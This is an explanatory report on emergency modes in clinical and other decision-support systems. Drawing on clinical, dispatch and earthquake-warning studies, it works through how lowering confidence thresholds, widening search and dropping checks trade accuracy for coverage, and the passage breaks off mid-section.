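# Emergency modes in decision-support systems: trading accuracy for coverage and keeping the change visible

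## What an emergency mode changes

An emergency mode is a setting in which a decision-support system deliberately searches more widely, answers at lower confidence or drops checks because time is short. Suppose a patient collapses on a hospital ward, and a clinician enters the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and a note about chest pain an hour earlier. The support tool ranks pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as the most likely cause, with an estimated probability of 0.62. The hospital has set the tool to show a diagnosis only at 0.9 or above, so the panel stays empty. That rule works well when the clinician has time to order a scan and wait for it, but now she has only minutes. An emergency mode could show her the 62% lead, which might be more useful than an empty panel. Whether it helps depends on how often such leads are wrong and whether she realises that the tool is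 using looser rules than usual.

### Confidence, silence and coverage

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, warnings or suggested answers while they decide. Researchers already build such systems for urgent care. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one that supports decisions about two life-saving interventions during the resuscitation of badly injured children.

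In an emergency, a person may not have time to review a system's recommendation before acting on it. US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, partly on condition that a clinician can independently review the basis of its recommendations. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet that condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. In one of the guidance's examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program stays under oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. An emergency mode in clinical software therefore seems to be subject to device regulation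 almost by definition.

The 0.62 in the collapse is a confidence score, the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Some products' scores measure something different. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a software layer for clinical models built on the rule of deferring when in doubt, scores how concentrated the model's probabilities are. With K possible answers and entropy H (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across them), the score is 1 − H / log K. Two candidate causes at 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of only 0.53, so a cut-off of 0.7 would hold back an answer to which the model gives a 90% probability. Anyone copying a cut-off from one product to another should first check what each score measures.

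A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches its results, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, warns that even accurate models can be overconfident when data are incomplete or have shifted. Data are usually incomplete in the first minutes after a collapse, so good calibration on full records is weak evidence that a system will be well calibrated in an emergency.

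The system answers when its confidence score s is at or above a cut-off τ, called the confidence threshold. When s < τ, it abstains, meaning that it withholds its answer and leaves the case to the person. Qiang and colleagues' triage model follows this rule. Systems are designed to abstain because models perform better on some kinds of cases than on others. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) treat giving no prediction as an alternative to a poor or even harmful one in cases where a model does badly.

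A threshold affects both coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate among those answers, which the research literature calls selective risk. If a system answers m of n cases and gets e of those answers wrong, its coverage is m/n and its error rate is e/m. Neither number means much alone, since a system can have a very low error rate if it answers hardly any cases. In Qiang and colleagues' model, the two fell together. When the model classified every patient in one large set of emergency-department records, its rate of under-triage (giving a patient too low an urgency) was 9.6%. When it answered only 80% of cases, the rate fell to 4.7%.

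### Three changes that need not come together

An emergency mode can show more candidates, lower the threshold, or drop checks. A designer can make any one of these changes without the other two.

Showing more candidates changes search breadth, which is how many sources the system looks through and how many candidate answers it shows. In the collapse, the tool might read old discharge letters as well as today's chart, or list five possible causes instead of the usual one. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold for whether the system answers a case and another for how many candidates the answer contains. Loosening only the second threshold gives the clinician longer lists in the cases the tool already answers, but the tool still doesn't answer the others.

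Lowering the confidence threshold lets the system show a suggestion it would otherwise withhold. With the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.9, pulmonary embolism appears on the screen with a confidence of 0.62. The system still shows only one suggestion, drawn from the same sources and subject to the same checks.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that works through a patient's record step by step and attaches a probability to each option. One patient with appendicitis had a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. The program's allergy check flagged its first choice, a combination containing ceftriaxone, and its second, which used cefazolin. The third combination passed. Without the check, the first order would have gone through, even with the same threshold and search.

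Some systems let the user skip a normally required check, which is called an override. In hospitals, an override on a medicine cabinet lets staff take out a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, as American Nurse describes in *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*. Similarly, the military "battle short" setting stops safety cut-outs from shutting equipment down in combat. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, counted 583 override-related error reports submitted to Pennsylvania's patient-safety reporting system in two years. This count doesn't show how often overrides go wrong, because nobody files an error report when an override gets a drug to a patient in time.

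Products tend to bundle several changes into one setting. The emergency mode in ClinicalPilot, a small software project, instructs a language model to list the three most critical diagnoses, put whatever kills fastest first, and aim for less than five seconds of thinking. The project documents this design but provides no evidence that it helps anyone.

Bundling the three changes has a drawback, because they fix different faults. If the tool gives no answer because the decisive fact is in an old letter it has not searched, a wider search may find that fact and justify higher confidence, while a lower threshold would only display the existing guess. If the tool has a good answer but a slow review step is delaying it, neither of those changes helps, and the designer has to decide whether the review is worth the wait. When all three change together and the answer is wrong, it is hard to tell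 which change caused the error.

### Emergency mode and fallback mode

A system enters an emergency mode because someone has decided, at the bedside or months earlier in a design meeting, that speed or coverage is temporarily worth more than the protection the system gives up. Every part of the system may still be working. A fallback mode, by contrast, is a reduced state that a system enters because part of it has failed or is under maintenance. For example, a diagnostic tool may carry on without blood results when the link to the laboratory goes down, or a prescribing screen may run without the drug-interaction database while engineers take it offline for an hour. Nobody wanted the loss, and the fallback mode only keeps the rest of the system running.

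The distinction between a system failure and a deliberate switch to emergency mode matters for deciding who is responsible and what has to happen before normal service returns, but it is much less visible to the person at the screen. A clinician who is used to allergy warnings takes the absence of a warning as a sign that the drug is safe. If the warnings are off, that inference is mistaken, whether a server failed or a colleague pressed the emergency button.

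People who rely on a safeguard that isn't working can do worse than people who have none. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 medical students nine invented patients each and planted one dangerous prescription in every case. When the software warned correctly, the students missed 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions. With no warning software, they missed 49.1%. When the software was running but failed to warn about them, they missed 77.8%.

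The researchers had told the students with no software that nothing was checking their orders and advised them to use the built-in drug reference. When the software failed, students had the same reference and had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, but most still missed the error. The faulty software also raised one false alarm per case, about a safe drug, which may have drawn attention away from the dangerous one, so the missing alert may not explain the whole gap. The experiment used students in a simulation and tested neither an emergency mode nor a fallback mode, but it gives a good reason to treat an unannounced loss of protection as a hazard of its own. A deliberate mode carries the same hazard, because the person who switches it on may have left the room by the time somebody else reads the screen.

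### A thousand collapses

This report uses one invented example for questions about thresholds. A tool names the cause of collapse in 1,000 cases. Its confidence is 0.9 or more in 500 cases, and 475 of those answers are right. Its confidence is between 0.7 and 0.9 in 200 cases, with 160 right; between 0.5 and 0.7 in 150 cases, with 90 right; and below 0.5 in the remaining 150, with 45 right. The confidence scores agree well with the results in each band, so the tool is calibrated.

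A hospital that sets the threshold at 0.9 gets the first 500 answers. Each time it lowers the threshold, it gets answers for another band of cases in addition to those already answered.

| Threshold | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Error rate in the newly added band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 25 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 65 | 70% | 9.3% | 20% |
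| 0.5 | 850 | 125 | 85% | 14.7% | 40% |
| None | 1,000 | 230 | 100% | 23% | 70% |

*MoBayes* (2026), which presents a clinical tool that can abstain, argues for judging such tools across the whole range of coverage, not at one threshold. The table shows why, since this tool would seem very reliable from the top row alone and mediocre from the bottom row alone.

The last column is the one to check before removing the threshold altogether. Doing so raises the error rate among all answers from 14.7% to 23%. The entire increase comes from the 150 added answers, of which 105 are wrong; the 850 answers the tool was already giving are no worse than before. A clinician who has heard that the tool is right 77% of the time has only a 30% chance of seeing the right cause when she looks at one of the added answers. She is also more likely than average to be looking at one if she turned the mode on because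 the tool had given no answer.

The same pattern appears in real data. Bao and colleagues ran their program on the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. At a threshold of 0.70, it answered 269 cases and got 4 wrong, or 1.5%. Extending the answers to the 70% of cases with the highest confidence added 113 diagnoses, 15 of them wrong. Of the remaining 164 diagnoses, 52 were wrong, or 32%, compared with 13% across all 546 cases.

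Unlike the invented tool, this program was not calibrated. Its mean confidence was 0.65, although about 86.5% of its diagnoses were right. This miscalibration did little harm to the sorting, because a threshold uses only how the scores rank the cases. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes the same point about abstaining systems in general. But a clinician who saw "65%" on a screen would trust most of the answers too little.

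Coverage was also uneven across diseases. At the 0.70 threshold, the program answered 130 of 148 appendicitis cases, all correctly, and these made up almost half of all its answers. It answered 5 of 15 cases of pulmonary embolism, 1 of 7 cases of bleeding around the brain and none of 13 cases of heart failure. Some of these groups are tiny, but a designer who takes "49% coverage" to mean help with half of all collapses could be badly mistaken. One general reason for such gaps, suggested by Pugnana and Ruggieri, is that standard abstention methods tend to withhold answers more often in the rarer class of cases.

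Bao and colleagues then removed the patient's history, which put the system in roughly the position of a clinician treating an unconscious stranger. At the same threshold, coverage fell from about 50% to 35%, while 97.5% of the answers still given were right. Across all cases, however, only 59.4% of diagnoses were right, so about 61% of those below the threshold were wrong, roughly twice the rate on full records. An emergency mode with no threshold would add these below-threshold diagnoses.

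## How far to lower the confidence threshold

A doubtful answer is worth showing when the expected harm from errors is less than the harm of giving no answer. C. K. Chow made this comparison a formal rule in 1970, and designers can use it to calculate a confidence threshold from the harm of a wrong answer and the harm of no answer.

### Chow's rule

Count a right answer as costing nothing. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, D the cost of silence, and p the probability that the tool's answer is right. If the tool shows its answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it stays silent, the cost is D. Showing the answer is cheaper when

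(1 − p)W < D.

Dividing by W gives 1 − p < D/W, which rearranges to

p > 1 − D/W.

The right-hand side is the best threshold, provided that the confidence score equals p. The threshold is 0.9 if a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as silence, 0.5 if it is twice as harmful, and zero if the two are equally harmful, in which case the tool should always answer. A designer can therefore justify suspending the threshold only when silence is at least as harmful as a wrong answer.

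Tools that choose between very few possibilities are an exception. If there are only two, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 already lets everything through. The exception hardly matters for a tool choosing among a dozen possible causes of collapse, because the most likely one can have a probability as low as about 0.08.

The rule doesn't need exact confidence scores, only scores that fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for not answering is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the threshold is 0.8. The system then answers whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

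The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of silence to the cost of a wrong answer, and an emergency can raise both. Silence costs more when the patient may die within minutes, but a wrong answer also costs more if it leads the clinician to give a clot-dissolving drug to someone who is bleeding internally. If both costs triple, the threshold should not change. The costs also differ between cases, and the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of silence vary by case.

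D is the harder cost to estimate because it depends on what the clinician does when the panel is empty. Suppose she would name the right cause herself with probability h, her mistakes cost as much as the tool's (W), and working alone causes a delay that costs L. Then D = (1 − h)W + L, and Chow's rule gives a threshold of h − L/W. If there is no delay, the tool should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. If she would be right 70% of the time and the delay costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer, the threshold falls to 0.5.

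This formula assumes that she adopts whatever the tool shows, which real clinicians often don't. It also needs her accuracy on cases the tool finds hard, which is probably lower than her average. Stronger models make showing nothing relatively more harmful. Microsoft AI's "Building Medical Superintelligence" (October 2026) reports a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right in 80% of simulated emergency cases and generalist physicians in 47%. An empty panel could therefore leave the decision to the less accurate of the two.

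### The costs of a thousand collapses

In the invented example of 1,000 collapses, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10. The total penalty for a threshold is then 10 for each wrong answer plus D for each case in which the tool gives no answer.

| Threshold | Wrong answers | Silent cases | Total cost if D = 1 | Total cost if D = 5 | Total cost if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 500 | 750 | 2,750 | 5,250 |
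| 0.7 | 65 | 300 | 950 | 2,150 | 3,650 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 150 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,750 |
| None | 230 | 0 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,300 |

The confidence threshold that minimizes the total penalty is 0.9 when the penalty for giving no answer is 1, and 0.5 when it is 5. When it is 10, having no threshold is best. Chow's rule gives these same values.

The best threshold falls because withholding an answer causes a greater loss, while the tool's error rate in each confidence band stays the same. Between 0.5 and 0.7, 40% of the answers are wrong, so showing one causes an average loss of 4. Withholding it is therefore better by 3 if withholding causes a loss of 1, but worse by 1 if withholding causes a loss of 5. By the same calculation, the two options break even when withholding causes a loss of 2 for answers between 0.7 and 0.9, and 7 for answers below 0.5.

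A hospital therefore doesn't need an exact figure for D, because 0.5 is the best of these four settings for any value between 4 and 7. People who disagree about whether the harm from silence is 4.5 or 6.5 can still agree on the threshold.

Showing the 150 answers with confidence below 0.5 breaks even when silence costs 7, but Chow's rule removes the threshold entirely only when silence costs 10. The figures differ because the table treats those answers as a block. If silence costs 8, showing the whole block is better than showing none of it, but Chow's threshold is 0.2, so the tool would do better still by withholding the answers below 0.2.

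An evaluation of an emergency mode should compare it with intermediate thresholds as well as with normal service. In the middle column, where silence carries a penalty of 5, removing the threshold lowers the total from 2,750 to 2,300, so the mode would look like a success if compared only with normal service. A threshold of 0.5 would have lowered the total to 2,000.

Teams that don't agree on costs can choose the coverage they want and set the threshold to match, as Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023) do in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*. To answer 85% of cases, a team sets the threshold at the 15th percentile of the confidence scores for past cases kept out of training. In one of their tests, on census records, a model with a threshold set for 90% coverage answered 90.4% of new cases and got 90.2% of those right.

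If a team recalculates the threshold on emergency records to meet a coverage target of 85%, and the tool's confidence is lower on those records, the threshold drops and lets weaker answers through. The procedure doesn't check whether those answers are better than no answer. A coverage target seems safest when the team also measures the error rate in the lowest confidence band that the threshold admits.

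### When a deadline is approaching

Chow's rule assumes that a tool that withholds an answer now cannot give one later. In the collapse, however, the tool could wait two minutes for a blood result and then answer. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best policy when waiting brings more evidence but the time available is uncertain.

In the model, a decision-maker chooses between two possible explanations. Evidence arrives one piece at a time, and each piece updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. After each piece, the decision-maker either chooses an explanation or waits for the next one. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice, a small amount for each step of waiting, and at least 0.5 for missing the deadline. The decision-maker doesn't know when the deadline will fall, only how likely it is at each step.

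The risk in choosing now is that the favoured explanation is wrong. Waiting takes time and may mean reaching the deadline before the next piece of evidence arrives, but these drawbacks are offset by how much the evidence is likely to improve the choice. That improvement is greatest when the odds are 50:50 and almost nothing when someone is nearly certain, so waiting is worthwhile only within a middle range of probabilities, and someone who is nearly certain should choose.

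As time passes without the deadline arriving, it becomes more likely to arrive at the next step. Waiting therefore becomes riskier, while a 20% chance of error is as bad as it was before. The range of confidence levels at which waiting is worthwhile shrinks and eventually disappears. Frazier and Yu proved that, under their assumptions, this range never widens again, so the confidence required for an answer should fall steadily as the deadline nears.

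They also computed the policy for particular cases. In their standard setting, each piece of evidence was weak (55:45 in favour of the true explanation), the deadline fell after 40 steps on average, and the penalty for missing it was twice the penalty for an error. When the deadline was less predictable, the required confidence began to fall sooner, because the decision-maker had to allow for the deadline coming early. Raising the penalty for a missed deadline also made the fall begin sooner, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that penalty. A designer who is unsure whether missing the deadline is twice or twenty times as bad as an error can therefore still get the timing about right.

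The proof depends on conditions that emergencies can break:

- Missing the deadline must cost at least half as much as an error. If it costs less, running out of time can be better than guessing, and the required confidence may rise instead.
- The deadline must become more likely the longer it holds off. A patient who is in great danger for ten minutes and then fairly safe for an hour doesn't fit this pattern.
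- The deadline must not depend on which explanation is true. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) points out that earlier deadline models made this assumption. It is doubtful for a collapse, since a torn aorta usually leaves less time than a small clot.

The result supports lowering the threshold as time runs out, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold should fall continuously or drop once when someone presses a button. The 1,000 collapses give a rough idea of how much the choice matters. Suppose the penalty for silence rises from 1 to 3 to 5 as the minutes pass, while the tool's scores stay the same. A sliding threshold would use 0.9, then 0.7, then 0.5, for penalties of 750, 1,550 and 2,000, or 4,300 in total. A switch that allows only 0.9 and 0.5 gives penalties of 750, 1,700 and 2,000, or 4,450 in total. Leaving the threshold at 0.9 throughout gives 5,250. The switch therefore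 saves 800 of the 950 points that the sliding threshold would save.

The switch loses little compared with a sliding threshold, and each of its positions has one coverage and one error rate, which a hospital can measure in advance and teach. With a sliding threshold, an answer with 0.62 confidence might appear for one patient and not for another whose emergency began three minutes later, and an empty panel would mean something different each minute. The software would also need the emergency's start time, which in many collapses nobody knows. A switch with two or three fixed positions seems the better default where a person reads the output. The case for a sliding threshold is stronger where software acts on the output directly and has a reliable clock.

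### When the scores are wrong

These calculations all treat the confidence score as a true probability. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* notes that Chow's rule solves the problem when the true probabilities are known, but that they are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks.

A moderate error in the confidence scores can change which threshold is better. Suppose the tool's answers with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are right only 40% of the time instead of 60%. Showing one of them then causes an average loss of 6, which is more than the loss from showing no answer, even at D = 5. The total loss at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 2,000 to 2,300, so 0.7 becomes the better setting, with a total loss of 2,150.

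If a hospital's tool has run at a threshold of 0.9 for years, the staff have seen only the answers that scored above 0.9. Those may be excellent, but the emergency mode would also show answers in a lower range of scores, which nobody at the hospital has compared with outcomes. Before lowering the threshold, the hospital should have the tool record its withheld answers for a few months, without showing them to staff, and check how many were right.

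In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested whether withholding uncertain predictions helps in intensive care. They trained models on 7,841 cases from a public dataset to detect 25 conditions from patients' electronic records and chest X-rays. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to a randomly chosen one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

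MedFuse, a model that combines records and X-rays, scored 0.739 on average, against 0.681 for records alone. The researchers then withheld its most uncertain predictions at a series of thresholds and averaged the results. The average fell to 0.705, but it would have risen if the uncertainty scores had been useful.

The effect varied widely around the average, depending on the condition. Withholding helped with respiratory failure, where the score rose from 0.817 to 0.872, and with heart failure. For acute cerebrovascular disease, the category that includes strokes, the score fell from 0.856 to 0.560, close to chance. For shock it fell from 0.820 to 0.748. The spread was about 0.2 for both, so the larger drop for cerebrovascular disease is considerably stronger evidence than the drop for shock.

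The way the study measured uncertainty probably explains much of the collapse for strokes. The study used entropy, which is highest when the estimate is 50%. Only 8% of the training patients had the condition, so most patients without it get a very low estimate, which counts as certain. A patient who does have a stroke might get an estimate of 40%. That is five times the usual rate and may be a very good warning even if it is a poor diagnosis, but the system withholds it because it counts as uncertain. Designers of emergency modes should be wary of a single confidence threshold when the dangerous condition is rare.

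Ordinary calibration checks did not reveal the problem. MedFuse's estimates differed from the observed rates by only 2.08 percentage points on average, but by 49.2 points among patients who had the condition in question. The second figure overstates the fault, because even a perfectly calibrated model can show a large gap among these patients. If it gives 100 patients an estimate of 30% and 30 of them have the condition, its estimate looks 70 points too low for those 30. Still, Lechuga López and colleagues found that withholding worked worst for the conditions with the largest errors of this kind, and the pattern held for two other models.

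Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average under withholding from 0.705 to 0.764, but the overall calibration error more than doubled, to 4.88 points. The researchers say the improvement varied by condition and was rarely statistically significant. The study covers one dataset from one hospital, so other tools may perform better.

It was also a comparatively easy test, because the test patients came from the same source as the training patients. Data from an emergency may be quite different from the data the developer used to fit the scores. Besides the gaps in the record, the X-ray may come from a portable machine, and someone may have opened the wrong patient's file. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* (2026) tested four medical models that read images and text. When given corrupted images, noisy text or images that didn't match the text, the models produced wrong answers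 with high confidence scores, which no threshold can catch.

Confidence scores can also be too low. The diagnostic program that Bao and colleagues tested was right far more often than its scores indicated, so applying Chow's rule to those scores would withhold many answers that should be shown. Whether the scores are too high or too low, the hospital should refit them on past emergencies, using only the information that was available at the moment someone would have switched the mode on.

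### Capping errors and listing candidates

A designer can set an error limit and use past cases to find the threshold that meets it, instead of trusting the scores. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) presents StratCP, a method of this kind that runs on top of an existing medical model without retraining it.

The hospital first chooses an error limit, such as 5%, and supplies past cases with known diagnoses. For each new patient and each possible diagnosis, StratCP uses those cases to judge how unusual such a high score would be if the diagnosis were wrong. It then selects as many patients as it can for immediate action while keeping the expected share of wrong diagnoses among them within the limit. A hospital can apply the limit to each diagnosis separately, which prevents a common, easy condition from hiding errors in a rare one.

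The remaining patients get a list of candidate diagnoses. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a list calibrated on all patients would contain the right diagnosis less often than the target rate. StratCP reruns its selection on the past cases, keeps only those it would have deferred, and uses them to decide how many candidates to list. With a target of 95%, the right diagnosis should be on the list for 95% of the deferred patients. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to group related diagnoses, so that a list contains conditions that need similar follow-up.

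Zitnik Lab compared StratCP with standard conformal prediction, which calibrates its lists on all patients together. In a test with 39 eye conditions and a 5% error limit, StratCP selected 119.2 patients on average with an error rate of 4.8%, while the standard method selected 97.5 with an error rate of 4.0%. In a second test, on detecting a treatment-relevant mutation in brain tumours, the error rate was 4.6% with StratCP and 9.6%, almost twice the limit, with the standard method. In a third, 95.4% of the patients StratCP selected as likely to survive at least 18 months did so, compared with 77.7% of those selected by a simple threshold on the model's top answer.

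An emergency mode could show the clinician a list of possible diagnoses, with a known chance of including the right one, instead of presenting a doubtful diagnosis as the answer. Pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.62, for example, could stay below the threshold for action and still appear as one of three candidates on the list.

StratCP's guarantee holds only if the past cases resemble the new ones, and the method needs labelled cases from the place where the hospital will use it. Emergencies are rare and varied, so a hospital may have few labelled examples of them. The tests used eye scans and tumour slides, which doctors have much more time to assess than a patient's collapse, and none involved an emergency.

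Unlike Chow's rule, a limit on the error rate does not account for how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In the 1,000 collapses, a limit of 15% would allow a threshold of 0.5. If the penalty for giving no answer is only 1, the total penalty at that threshold is 1,400, compared with 750 at a threshold of 0.9.

### Cardiac arrest in emergency calls

When someone's heart stops at home, an emergency dispatcher can talk the caller through chest compressions, but must first recognise the arrest from what the frightened caller describes. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, report that dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests.

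Blomberg's team ran a machine-learning model on recordings of all 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service in 2014. Of these, 918 were for cardiac arrests, according to *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024), part of a review by ILCOR, an international resuscitation committee. The model detected 84.1% of the arrests (its sensitivity), against 72.5% for the dispatchers. It correctly raised no alarm in 97.3% of the other calls (its specificity), against 98.8% for the dispatchers. It was also faster, with a median time of 44 seconds against 54.

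Because arrests are so rare, even a loss of 1.5 points in specificity matters. The following example compares a cautious setting with a more sensitive one across 10,000 calls, 100 of them arrests, using round numbers close to the study's.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Arrests found | Arrests missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 99% | 75 | 25 | 99 | 43% |
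| 85% and 97% | 85 | 15 | 297 | 22% |

The more sensitive setting finds 10 more arrests and adds 198 false alarms, because the two-point drop in specificity applies to all 9,900 calls without an arrest. Fewer than 5% of the 208 additional alarms are correct. The change is worth making only if missing an arrest is at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be so, since a patient can die if an arrest is missed, while a false alarm usually wastes an ambulance trip. But false alarms also take ambulances away from other patients.

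Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on how common arrests are. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were arrests, the same change would find 1 more arrest and still add about 200 false alarms. If 1,000 were arrests, it would find 100 more and add 180 false alarms. This is a good reason to restrict an emergency mode to cases that somebody has already judged to be serious. A threshold that would cause too many false alarms on an ordinary ward may be reasonable for patients who have just collapsed.

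The team then tested the model on live calls (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). For 16 months, the model analyzed calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. When the probability crossed a fixed threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. The system showed the dispatcher an alert in one group and only recorded it in the other. The main analysis covered the 654 calls for which a national registry later confirmed an arrest and no other exclusion applied.

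Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of the arrests, and those who didn't see them recognised 90.5%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest. Yet the model performed as well as it had on the recordings. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests, and the dispatchers detected 77.5%.

The trial still allows an estimate of what the threshold could achieve. If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, an increase of 2.7% in the service's total. That is about 28 additional responses for each additional arrest recognised. Of the alerts shown to dispatchers, 82% were false. A city might still accept this increase in responses, but the researchers call for better specificity as well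 as more training.

The design may understate the possible benefit, because every dispatcher worked with alerts on some calls and may have become more watchful for arrests in general. Servers were also down for about a quarter of the calls, although the researchers found no sign that the outages favoured either group. Other evidence is scarce. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2026), a systematic review, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

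### A threshold for each action

In earthquake early warning, people have no time to review an alert before it goes out, because it may arrive only seconds before the shaking. Sensors near the source detect the first waves, software estimates how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere, and phones or machines receive an alert if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) studied how well a warning system could perform if it knew an earthquake's size and location the moment the ground began to break. Even then, the shaking at any one place typically differs from the best estimate by a factor of about two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and counted missed and false alerts for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity.

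| Alert when the probability of damage reaches | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 70% |

In the middle row, a system that alerts whenever damage is more likely than not misses almost three-quarters of the damaging earthquakes. This happens because most damage-level shaking comes from small earthquakes, each of which was unlikely to cause any. Only a tiny proportion of small earthquakes shake some places unexpectedly hard, but they are far more common than large ones.

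To find the best threshold, Minson and colleagues compared the cost of damage with the cost of protective action. Let r be the first divided by the second, and suppose that for each correct alert there are f false alerts and m missed earthquakes. Measure everything in units of one protective action. Without a warning system, the damage costs r(1 + m). With one, the correct and false alerts cost 1 + f, and the missed earthquakes cost rm. The share of the original cost that the system saves is therefore

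(1 − (1 + f)/r) / (1 + m).

If damage costs 100 times as much as the action, alerting at a probability of 0.5 saves 28% of the cost of having no warnings. Alerting at 0.05 saves 80%, although 79% of the alerts are then false. If damage costs only twice as much as the action, low thresholds become harmful. By the same formula, alerting at 0.5 then saves about 8%, while alerting at 0.1 costs the user about 50% more than having no warnings.

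The rule resembles Chow's. If acting always costs 1 and prevents damage worth r with probability p, acting is worthwhile when p > 1/r. Dropping under a desk takes almost no effort, so a person should do it on very weak evidence. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor calls for much stronger evidence because it costs more than $250 million, a figure Minson and colleagues cite. The same warning system can serve both users with different thresholds.

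Clinical tools could work in the same way. A 30% chance of pulmonary embolism may be enough reason to fetch an ultrasound machine, which takes a minute and harms nobody, but it is a poor reason to give a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. A designer can list the actions that an answer might prompt and set a threshold for each, instead of choosing a single emergency threshold. This also makes the harm of a mistake easier to estimate, because a clinician can judge the harm of an unnecessary scan more easily than the harm of "a wrong answer".

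Real systems have to work with early, imperfect estimates. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (2025) replayed the earthquakes that struck Türkiye in February 2023 through warning software. The software could send its first alert for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake within 4 seconds, although it underestimated the size of the largest earthquakes and at first put one of them in the wrong place. With low alert thresholds, places that later shook severely would have had up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning. The low thresholds thus increased warning time as well as coverage, because the system didn't have to wait for the estimate to grow.

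A confidence threshold can't control every cause of false alerts. On 4 December 2025, the ShakeAlert system in the United States warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. In *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), USGS, which runs the system, attributes the error to a combination of problems involving data from five seismometers. The system's operations lead told KQED that this was its first "through and through" false alert. In the letter *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025), members of Congress complain that the alert reached people hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area and ask what criteria determine when alerts go out.

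The system compares its estimate with the threshold, so the threshold gives little protection when sensor data indicate an earthquake that isn't happening. A low threshold also extends the false alert to more distant places. Designers who lower the threshold in an emergency mode therefore have an added reason to keep the checks on incoming data, even if they drop other checks to save time.

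## Widening the search without burying the right answer

When a tool gives no answer because it hasn't searched the right source, an emergency mode has to widen the search instead of lowering the threshold. A wider search finds more right answers but many more wrong ones, and a clinician has to choose among them while the patient is in danger. The designer has to decide which sources to add, how many candidates to show and how to rank them.

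### Which sources to add

A source is worth adding if it often holds the right answer when the usual sources don't, without causing too much delay or adding too many wrong candidates. A hospital can measure this by rerunning past emergencies with and without each source. If adding old discharge letters puts the right cause on the list in 20 more cases out of 1,000, and adding records from other hospitals does so in 2, there is much more reason to include the letters in the emergency mode.

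Sometimes the right answer is already in the sources, under a name that the search doesn't recognise. A nurse who types a drug's brand name into an index of generic names gets nothing, however many drugs the index covers. The way to solve this problem is to add synonyms rather than sources.

Adding a source to a search can also remove a check without anyone deciding to. When a medicine cabinet shows only the drugs in a patient's profile, a pharmacist has normally reviewed each order. A search of the whole cabinet also shows drugs that nobody has reviewed for that patient. A missing synonym and the lack of a review both contributed to a patient's death in Tennessee in 2017.

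### How many candidates to show

In the invented example of 1,000 collapses, the tool's first answer is right in 770 cases. Suppose the right cause is among its top three in 900 cases and its top ten in 970, and the clinician needs 20 seconds to check each candidate.

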